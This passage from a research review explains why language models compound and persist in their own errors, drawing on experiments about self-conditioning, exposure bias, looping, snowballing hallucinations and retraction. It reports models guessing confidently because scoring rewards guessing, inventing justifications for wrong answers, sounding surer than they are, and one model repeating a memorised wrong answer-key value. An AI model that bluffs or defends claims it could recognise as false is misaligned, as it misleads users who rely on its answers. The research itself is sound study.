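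Neither version worked everywhere. On MMLU-Redux, filtering raised Qwen3-32B's score from 23.9% to 39.1%, still far below the 70.6% it scored with no draft. Both versions also at least double the computation. If the draft contains nothing useful, leaving it out works better and takes less computation.

For the second remedy, Cheng and colleagues wrote 80,000 training examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with correct drafts and half with failed ones. For a correct draft, the example showed the model confirming the solution and reusing it. For a failed draft, it showed the model finding the mistake and then solving the problem as though it had never seen the draft.

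After training, the model's score with a failed draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three contests. With a correct draft, its average over the four contests fell from about 73% to 48%, close to the 50.7% it scored without a draft before training. The training seems to have unintentionally taught the model to disregard good drafts more thoroughly than bad ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers had a smaller effect, adding 2 to 5 points with a failed draft. Deleting the instruction to check the draft raised the average more than either form of training.

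### Why thinking helped in only one of the experiments

Thinking removed the effect of past mistakes in the running-sum task but not in Cheng's problems. Differences between the models can't fully explain the contrasting results, because both teams tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. The tasks differed in what a model could do with the mistakes.

In the running sum, a thinking model could ignore its past answers. Every word the user had named was still in the context, so the model could in principle add up all the values again. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. The software also deleted the reasoning from previous turns, which left the wrong totals in the context with no argument for them. Reinforcement learning may have helped too, since it rewards a model for solving the task rather than for producing a likely continuation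 of the text.

Cheng's prompts made the draft hard to ignore because they directed the model to examine it line by line, and the draft contained a capable model's whole chain of reasoning. The problems were ones that such models often get wrong, so a reader who followed the argument might well find it convincing, and thinking more about the draft would mean spending more time on the mistake.

This explanation also fits Sinha's finding that asking the thinking models to verify their last total barely helped, but neither team tested the explanation directly. One test would be to delete the earlier words from the running sum, so that a thinking model had to rely on its last total. If the explanation is right, past mistakes should then affect thinking models as well.

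Much of an agent's work resembles Cheng's problems more than the running sum, because each step uses files, notes or conclusions from earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs on three established tests and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But they looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may do that just because the task is too hard for it.

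An agent's mistakes can also survive outside its context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) notes that the experiments on self-conditioning planted errors in a history that wasn't connected to an environment. If an agent has saved a faulty file, deleting that step from its history leaves the file in place. The paper finds that cleaning the history does harm in such cases. This is likely because the agent loses the record it would need to find the fault. *Feedback That Backfires* similarly objects that clearing the context after a failed attempt also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong.

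## What in the way models are built and trained could cause this?

The experiments with planted mistakes show that errors in a model's context can lead to further errors, but they don't explain why. Most of the proposed causes lie in how developers train models. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model to give a high probability to each next token in a vast collection of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning, they do the same with example answers written by people or by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning normally comes last and trains the model using its own attempts.

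### No practice at continuing from mistakes

In the first two stages, the context always comes from the training text. If a model would have written "three" where the text has "four", training adjusts the probabilities but keeps "four" in the context. The model therefore never has to continue from its own "three" during these stages, as it would have to in use. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If it affects a model, the model should do worse after its own mistakes than after correct text, and the damage should grow as the output gets longer.

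The classic result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound like this:

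J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, and ε is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters. J(π) and J(π*) are the expected total costs of the learner and the expert, where the cost of each step is at most 1.

The square comes from multiplying two quantities that both grow with the length of the task. The learner has T chances to leave the expert's route, so it can expect to leave it at most Tε times. Once it has left, it faces situations the training data never covered and may get every remaining step wrong, adding at most T mistakes. Their product is T²ε.

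Suppose a learner makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps while on the expert's route. If it returned to the route after every mistake, it would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If it never returned and got every later step wrong, it would average about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length would nearly quadruple the number of mistakes.

Ross and colleagues point out that some tasks do behave this badly, but they prove that the growth is merely linear when the learner has a low error rate in the situations it gets itself into and an expert taking over there could recover within a few steps. Their training method, DAgger, aims to lower that error rate. The learner acts, an expert marks the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner trains on these corrections together with the earlier data.

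A language model should meet the condition about getting back on course in much of what it does, because it can withdraw a false claim in one sentence. An agent that has deleted the only copy of an experiment is closer to the worst case. The bound therefore shows only that errors can compound after training on correct examples.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found some evidence of the mismatch in a small reasoning model trained on reasoning written by two larger models. The mismatch, measured from the models' next-token probabilities, generally increased as the reasoning got longer. This fits the prediction, but differences in probabilities don't directly measure errors, and some may only reflect differences in style. The paper also found that the larger models' predictions shifted when they read the small model's text, so a stronger model may be a less reliable teacher when it has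 to correct a weaker model's attempts.

Diab's small text-editing models allow a more direct test of whether a model needs practice to repair its mistakes. Models trained without examples of self-correction never deleted anything. Those trained with such examples caught repeated tokens and removed about half of the tokens wrongly copied from nearby text, but they rarely caught a plausible wrong word. Their training had included both repeated and wrongly copied tokens, so practice helped mainly with those kinds of mistake.

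### A model's own output as evidence

A different explanation applies even to a model that predicts its training text perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

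If the model observes the expert opening box 1, Bayes' rule gives:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the chance that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the chance that the expert opens it when the prize is elsewhere. The conclusion is correct, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is.

Now the model has to choose. It has no information, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Its choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, so the probability should not change:

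P(prize in 1 | do(model opens 1)) = ½

The "do" marks an action that the model chose rather than observed. But a language model adds its choice to the context and conditions on it like any other text. It therefore uses the first formula and predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third (0.25 ÷ 0.75). But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice multiplies those odds by six (0.6 ÷ 0.1). Together, the two effects double the odds, so the model's probability for machine 3 rises from 20% to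 33% after a loss, when it should fall to about 8%. Each further loss on that machine doubles the odds again.

A mistaken assumption about where the evidence came from can cause this kind of persistence even when the model's arithmetic is correct. In one of three published runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and was not the best. In another run, the model also settled on a wrong machine. When it instead treated its choices as its own actions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

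In ordinary text, the information hidden from the model is whatever the writer knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason to, so the model doubles down on its guess and treats Maxwell as the author in its later predictions.

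Ortega and colleagues note that the effect of self-delusion is small when the rest of the context already determines the answer. Self-delusion is therefore a good candidate explanation for invented facts but a poor one for the "seventeen" conversation, where the context included the correct spelling.

It might also help explain self-conditioning. Douglas and colleagues point out that a predictive model uses past actions to infer what kind of agent is acting. Wrong totals in a running sum would then be evidence of a careless writer, who would be likely to make more mistakes. This is conjecture, because the running-sum experiments did not test what the models inferred about the writer.

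The same kind of inference can make a model avoid a good plan. In a game from the same paper, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games. A model trained on their games therefore prefers to start with a heart, even though if it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the later rounds and win.

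### Testing self-delusion

Douglas and colleagues produced self-delusion in a small model trained on a padlock game. The lock has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, while the other five change. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so the lock always opens once they set the last switch. The model can only guess the five changing settings, but it learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses too.

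The team then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. This removed most of its false confidence. The KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the training gave the model no more information about the code, and its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

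*Shaking the foundations* and the padlock experiment show that self-delusion can happen, but it has not been proven to explain doubling down in large language models. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It took answers in which three models had made a false claim, replaced that claim, and had the models continue. The share of answers with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so many of the later errors depended on the original claim.

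However, true and false replacements had no detectably different effect. When asked about the facts separately, the models were right in only 2 of 111 cases, so they mostly lacked the information they were elaborating on. The paper does not establish whether the original claim supported the later errors or whether a new opening just happened to produce fewer fabrications. The result is compatible with self-delusion, but also with a model that keeps its text consistent.

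To avoid self-delusion, a model would at least have to distinguish its own words from text from other sources. Some models can do this. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) had five chat models read answers written by themselves and by one another, and measured the entropy of their predictions, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Every model was most confident when reading its own answers. A version of Llama 3.1 70B that had only been pretrained showed no such difference.

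But these models became more confident, whereas Ortega's argument requires them to discount their own words. In one experiment, the researchers added a single token to a chat model's context, and the model's uncertainty fell more when the token was less surprising. If this also holds for a mistake to which the model assigns high probability, the model may become more confident after making it. G. and Lindsey did not test mistakes, so this too is conjecture.

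G. and Lindsey's results also support Silver and colleagues' caution that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. When G. and Lindsey made a model begin its answer on a topic it would not have chosen, its uncertainty rose, and a planted error may have the same effect.

### Few retractions in finished texts

People usually correct their drafts before publishing, so a finished text contains the conclusion but not the discarded attempts. A model trained on such texts might learn that a claim is normally followed by support for it. If this is right, retractions should be rare in training data, and adding more should make models better at correcting themselves.

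*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) analysed 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and checking were infrequent. There seems to be no comparable count for essays, news or other argumentative writing, where the hypothesis matters just as much.

Models may learn to take back claims even from rare examples. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that self-reflection already develops during pretraining. Even in models that seldom reflect in their answers, internal activity differs between reflective passages and others. A lack of retractions in the training data therefore better explains why models seldom take back a claim unprompted than why they might be completely unable to.

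Adding corrections to the training data helps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial school mathematics problems in which some wrong steps were followed immediately by corrections. These models were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free data. *Cognitive Behaviors* similarly found that models gained more from later reinforcement learning when their pretraining data was enriched with examples of behaviours such as backtracking. Both results concern mathematics, and neither shows that a lack of such examples makes a model defend a false claim in conversation.

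Fine-tuning may reinforce the pattern. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) argues that human demonstrations and ratings strongly favour polished answers over answers that contain a mistake and its correction. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that treating every training example as an expert's work implies that all the preceding steps are correct, so a model that makes a mistake continues as though it had not. This argument is plausible, but the paper does not support it with an experiment.

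### Scores that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of where many false statements come from. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

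Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing raises the average score whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would earn p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, and guessing would help only when p was above one half.

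Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 a question much like Husk's, how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring explains confident guesses better than it explains persistence. A model gains a point when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, so the scoring gives it no reason to ignore a correction. The scoring does discourage a model from withdrawing a doubtful answer when it has no better one, which could lead it to defend that answer. But the argument is about guessing, and applying it to doubling down is conjecture.

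Reinforcement learning can also reinforce mistaken reasoning if the reward depends only on the final answer, because a solution in which two mistakes cancel out gets full reward. If the model instead catches an early mistake but makes another in the last line, it gets no reward, and training makes the whole attempt less likely, including the correction. Over many attempts, harmful steps should still occur more often in failures than in successes, so the model gets some noisy information about where it goes wrong.

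*Self-Correction Bench* argues that final-answer rewards are useful because a model that makes a mistake and repairs it earns as much as one that makes no mistake, so training can reinforce the repair. Whether these rewards reinforce repair more than persistence probably depends on how often the model's attempts already contain successful repairs. There is little direct evidence that final-answer rewards cause persistence.

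### Why reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues studied models that repeat themselves endlessly. They gave several open reasoning models problems from the AIME and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is. The software always picks the most probable token at temperature 0 and picks less probable ones more often as the temperature rises.

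All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the model whose reasoning it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more than the original, so the team concludes that imperfect learning is a key cause. Harder problems also produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

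One way this can happen is that the step that makes progress is hard to learn but a step that goes back is easy. Suppose the training data take the right step 70% of the time and restart 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from four others will divide the 70% among all five:

probability of each possible next step = 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14

probability of restarting = 0.30

At temperature 0, the model restarts every time, even though the right step was more than twice as common in its training data.

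To test this, the team trained small models on a maze with a start, a junction and five paths, only one of which led to the goal. Choosing the right path required looking ahead to where it ended. At temperature 0, the models often went back and forth between the start and the junction. They reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. Shorter paths made the choice easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

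Models can also loop when there is nothing hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the paths in the training examples were chosen at random, with a return to the start after each wrong one. A perfect learner would give each of the five paths a probability of 20%. The trained model's probabilities were off by a few percentage points, and it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the start. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable path, however small its lead, so it took its most-visited path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of attempts.

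The model's errors were correlated over time even when it hadn't acted on them. Its second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits to the junction, although it never took the second-ranked option at temperature 0. Self-conditioning can't explain this, because it depends on the model's past choices being in the context. Similarly, the model that kept misapplying the rule for divisibility by 11 may have repeated the mistake because the same faulty tendency was still there when it started over, not because of its first attempt.

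Repetition can strengthen a loop once it has begun. In the first maze, the researchers made one in every thousand training examples a pure loop. This hardly affected the model at the start of an attempt, but after it had looped several times, its probability of restarting rose towards 1.

Randomness in sampling helps a model escape a loop, but it doesn't teach the model which step is right. In the maze with equally likely paths, higher temperatures raised success to about 99%, and the attempts were about as short as a perfect learner's. Randomness helped less when the right step was hard to learn. Even after the team added some exploration of wrong paths to the training data, the model succeeded only 72% of the time at temperature 1, and its attempts were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

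The team removed the loops caused by correlated errors by changing the training examples to slightly favour untried paths. But the mazes are much simpler than mathematics, and it is still uncertain how much of the looping in real models comes from each mechanism. One example from a real model fits the idea that the next step was too hard to learn. When the team cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B just before it began to loop and had QwQ-32B continue from the same text, QwQ made progress.

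### What reinforcement learning should change

Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which should reduce exposure bias. It should also reduce self-delusion, because the model learns what its own choices lead to. Douglas and colleagues prove that a model trained repeatedly on its own successful attempts approaches the best possible strategy, as long as it starts with some chance of taking every action. But their proof covers only small, finite tasks, and a language model can't practise every situation it might meet.

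The results from language models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Sinha found that past errors stopped affecting Qwen3 models when the models could think. Reinforcement learning should produce this result, but thinking also let the models recalculate the sum, which could also explain it. G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training stages. The difference in its confidence between its own text and other models' text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning only widened it. The model therefore didn't need training on its own attempts to distinguish its own text, and the experiment doesn't show whether it became better at correcting itself.

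Reinforcement learning can make up for missing retractions if it rewards answers that the model reached by correcting itself. *Self-Correction Bench* finds that models trained this way often use phrases that mark a correction, much as DeepSeek-R1 began to write "wait" more often. Using these phrases more doesn't necessarily make corrections more successful. In the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning, reasoning past the first answer helped barely more after the training than before it.

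The evidence on whether reinforcement learning affects looping is mixed. A version of Phi-4 with a small amount of reinforcement learning looped about as often as the version without it. But QwQ-32B, which had much more of this training, looped far less than the Qwen model of the same size that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Those two models also learned from different data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the difference.

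As long as a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", reinforcement learning would reward lucky guesses and make guessing more common.

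## Can a model tell that it is wrong while it carries on?

Scoring may encourage a model to guess, but it doesn't explain why the model would go on to support a guess it could recognise as wrong. To test whether a model can recognise its own false claims, researchers take one from an answer and ask the model about it in a separate conversation. In some experiments, models reject most of their false claims when asked this way, but seldom withdraw them in the original answer.

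### Answering first and explaining afterwards

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working something out. A third asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and all the numbers were prime. Another third asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The rest listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

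The models were GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Both gave "yes" or "no" as their first token more than 95% of the time and explained the answer afterwards. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. They justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685.

The team then opened a new session and asked each model about the false claims in its explanations, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67.4% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87.0%. Zhang and colleagues call these recognised claims snowballed hallucinations, because the models seem to have produced them only for consistency with the first word of their answers.

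These percentages probably overstate how well the models could recognize their errors. The claims in the second test were all false, so a model biased toward answering "no" would have scored well without checking them. The examples in which a model supplied the right fact are more convincing. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that Hale had gone to Bowdoin.

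Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to models giving an answer before explaining it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and theoretical results suggest that this is too little to test a large number for primality or trace a route through a large network. On some questions, the model therefore has to guess its first word and then fit an explanation to it. When the team added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models made no errors on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions.

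When the models reasoned before answering, snowballing persisted in the answers they still got wrong. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city that had only two, then invented the third. It rejected the invented flight when asked about it separately.

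Most of the errors in 2023 happened because older models gave their answer before the explanation. Current reasoning models avoid this because they reason first without being told to. But the voice mode in the "seventeen" conversation still answered first, giving its count before it spelled the word.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise it or because it never checks. To separate the two, Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* presents the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the error. In the other, the model has to continue from an answer of its own that contains it. The blind spot measures the difference:

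blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer ÷ accuracy after an error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, because 20% is 75% lower than 80%. In the simplest example, the error is answering 3 to 1 + 1. The model corrected the error when the user made it, but when its own reply already contained "The answer is 3", it ended the reply without a correction.

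The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The 2,047 test items ranged from trivial questions to long mathematical solutions with real errors made by language models. Two closed models also had large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did slightly better on school problems when the error was its own (91.6%) than when it was the user's (88.9%).

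The comparison rules out a simple lack of knowledge as the explanation, but it doesn't show that models are biased towards their own work. A user who proposes an answer is implicitly asking the model to judge it, whereas a model that has just stated an answer has finished its task and can stop. Tsui therefore attributes the difference to the roles of user and assistant rather than to who wrote the answer.

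Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from an error in its own answer 4.5% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it achieved with reasoning on. The model could therefore usually correct the error, but rarely did so without the added word. All the test items contain an error, however, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

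Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models' internal activity shifted in a consistent direction when the same error appeared in their own answer instead of the user's message. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly shifted the activity along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

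The blind spot probably comes from fine-tuning. In five common collections of example answers, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of these examples were not about mathematics, but the model still improved on mathematics problems, which suggests it learned a general habit of reconsidering its answers.

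The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors, and models are much worse at recognising errors they have made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have had the knowledge to catch more, because a model can overlook an error in a user's message that it would find with more effort. The gap still supports Silver and colleagues' warning that planted errors may be unusually easy to spot.

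The word "wait" is also an unreliable sign that a model is reconsidering. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined how three reasoning models began their sentences before and after they settled on an answer. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common afterward as before. Adding "Wait" can restart a model that has stopped too soon, but a reasoning model may also write the word when its answer is no longer likely to change.

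### What the model treats as true at the moment

If a model can recognise its answer as wrong in another conversation, it might also detect the error while answering but not mention it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested this with requests such as naming a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked in a separate conversation where she was born. Yang and Jia kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, then had it continue from each one to see whether it would retract the answer without being asked.

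The three models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, seldom retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers to questions like the one about politicians and 14.8% of those to questions about the children of celebrities' parents. The other two models retracted 11 to 13% on the first set and at most 3% on the second. When a model did retract an answer, the answer was usually wrong.

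Yang and Jia examined the models' internal activity with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers inside a network into a score. They trained it to separate correct from incorrect answers to general-knowledge and science questions, then applied it just after each model had named a person. The score was a poor guide to whether the name was correct but a good guide to whether the model would retract it. In most cases, then, the models' internal activity after a wrong name resembled the activity that normally goes with a correct answer, so they were not detecting an error and failing to report it.

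Yang and Jia call this score the model's momentary belief and showed that it affects behaviour. When they shifted the internal activity towards "incorrect" at the last token of the name, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. When they shifted it towards "correct", the models almost never retracted. The probe predicted retraction much better than the model's uncertainty about its next token did.

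The shift worked partly by changing whether the model kept writing. Without it, Llama stopped right after the name 74% of the time on the first set of questions. Shifted towards "incorrect", it almost never did, and it often went on to mention the person's birthplace or profession, which could expose the mistake. Yang and Jia then added only the word "is" after the name, without changing the internal activity, so that Llama had to continue. Retractions on the first set rose from 25.8% to 57.4%, so stopping too soon explains many of the missing retractions there. It explains none of them on the celebrity questions, where retractions did not rise (14.8% and 14.3%).

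The results also complicate attempts to judge whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity. Yang and Jia note that earlier probes often worked well on artificial true and false statements but failed on unfamiliar data. They suggest that such probes detect what a model currently treats as true, which can differ from the facts and from the model's answers elsewhere. Fine-tuning Llama to confirm correct answers and reject wrong ones raised its retraction rates to 84.5% and 90.3% and made its probe scores match the facts more closely.

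"Belief" means something different here than in the MASK benchmark, which infers a model's belief from consistent answers to neutral questions. By that standard, the model believes that Clinton was born outside New York, although by the probe's standard it briefly believes that she is a correct answer. This difference shows how a model can contradict what it knows without intending to deceive. But Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often retract answers, so their results mainly describe models that answer immediately.

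### Doubt that fades after a false claim

Researchers can also look for signs of error by tracking a model's uncertainty token by token. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models write long factual answers, used Claude with web search to label their claims as supported or unsupported, and then compared two measures around the first unsupported claim.

One is entropy, which is high when the model is uncertain about the next token. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. The other measure compares the model's probability for a token with that of a larger reference model:

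disagreement = ln(model's probability ÷ reference model's probability)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.1, their disagreement on that token is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8. Chakrabarti measured the average and spread of this disagreement over the tokens the model might choose. The spread is large when the two models differ strongly on some tokens but not on others.

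Entropy and disagreement both rose at the first unsupported claim. Entropy then fell halfway back to normal in less than one token, while the average and spread of the disagreement took three to five tokens to do the same. Chakrabarti concludes that the model's own uncertainty stops signalling danger while the danger remains. Semantic entropy, a common detector, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Its signal was also about 30% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another one than for the first in a series.

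After a made-up birth year, the next word may be easy to predict whether or not the year is right, so the quick drop in entropy doesn't mean that the model has become confident in its claim. Disagreement with a larger model is also an imperfect sign of error, since the larger model can be wrong or just assign higher probability to other wording.

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim follows another:

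relative risk = chance of an unsupported claim after an unsupported one ÷ chance after a supported one

This ratio rose steadily with size, from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters) to 1.71 in one with 8 billion, while the chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying each ratio by the matching percentage gives the chance of an unsupported claim after another unsupported one, which is about 80% for the small model and 50% for the large one. The large model was therefore less likely to make an unsupported claim in either case, but its chance of making one was about 21 percentage points higher after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, compared with 6 points for the small model.

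Part of the increase in the ratio is unavoidable. When the chance after a supported claim is already 74%, the ratio can't exceed 1.35, because no chance can exceed 100%. However, the gap in percentage points also grew, so this limit doesn't explain the whole trend. Differences in difficulty between topics are a more serious problem. Chakrabarti tried to reduce their influence by using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but difficulty still varies between these answers and within each one. Some of the effect may therefore come from the task, as with the agents' clustered mistakes.

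Chakrabarti provides better evidence from an intervention. While six models were writing, a larger model was used to reduce the spread of the disagreement without changing its average. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Intervening only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. This suggests that what happens just after a mistake matters, although the larger model's knowledge may account for some of the improvement. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve, since the intervention needs a stronger model running alongside.

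Larger models were more reliable overall in the paper's data, though its title could suggest the opposite. On one set of questions, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2% in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Over the course of an answer, the largest model's error rate grew by about 153%, compared with 14% for the smallest. But it started so much lower that it ended at roughly 28%, while the smallest model's ended at 72%. The study excludes chains of thought, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model's doubts fade in the same way.

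In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict failure from a model's token-by-token uncertainty in its written reasoning, using either the beginning of the reasoning or all of it. For some combinations of model and test, the beginning predicted failure better than the whole text. The team calls this committed failure. For others, the whole text worked better, which suggests that the model stayed uncertain throughout. Their framework's predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations.

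When a model has committed to a mistaken line of reasoning, sampling more answers may not expose the mistake, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time. But the evidence that models commit in this way is indirect. Many of the classifier's inputs are averages over the text, so brief uncertainty near the beginning would count for less as the text got longer, even if the model had not committed to anything.

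Recent models can still sound surer than they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The model also made up facts slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, though it was more accurate overall.

### Recognising an answer as wrong and repeating it

During training, some Claude models have done the reverse of what Yang and Jia observed, stating that an answer was wrong but continuing to give it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this answer thrashing. In its example, the model correctly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but repeatedly writes 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and corrects itself several times. At one point it suggests that a demon has possessed it. In its final response, it derives 24 again but gives the answer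 as 48.

The model persisted in answering 48, but this was hardly doubling down, because most of its arguments were against that answer. It persisted because the answer key in its training data wrongly listed 48 for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for writing it. Anthropic traced the output to an internal feature that promotes the answer "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer, and its correct calculation could not reliably override it.

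In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview and revised its explanation. The model also got stuck on things like variable names in code, so a wrong answer key was not always the cause. The cause may be memorised sequences of many kinds. The model usually recovered and gave the right output, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

Averaged over 40 cases, the model's internal representations of concepts such as "stubborn" and "outraged" became more active when it first wrote the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. This fits the model's written remarks that something had gone wrong, but it doesn't show that the model felt anything.

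Answer thrashing is very rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. The company did not see it in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6. Answer thrashing therefore explains few everyday mistakes, but it shows that a model can recognise an error and still fail to correct it.

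### Not knowing, not checking and not changing

A model that doesn't know the relevant fact can't be expected to correct itself by rereading its answer. How often models lack the fact depends heavily on the questions. In Zhang's experiment, where the claims were easy to check, GPT-4 recognised most of its false claims, but in *From Architecture to Output* the models mostly lacked the facts they were elaborating on.

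Other models can find the mistake but don't check. Llama did this when it stopped after a politician's name, as did Qwen3-32B, which usually recovered once "Wait" made it continue. Reasoning models are much less prone to this, judging by their small blind spots. But checking helps only if it changes the model's assessment, and on the celebrity questions Llama usually kept its answer even when it had to continue.

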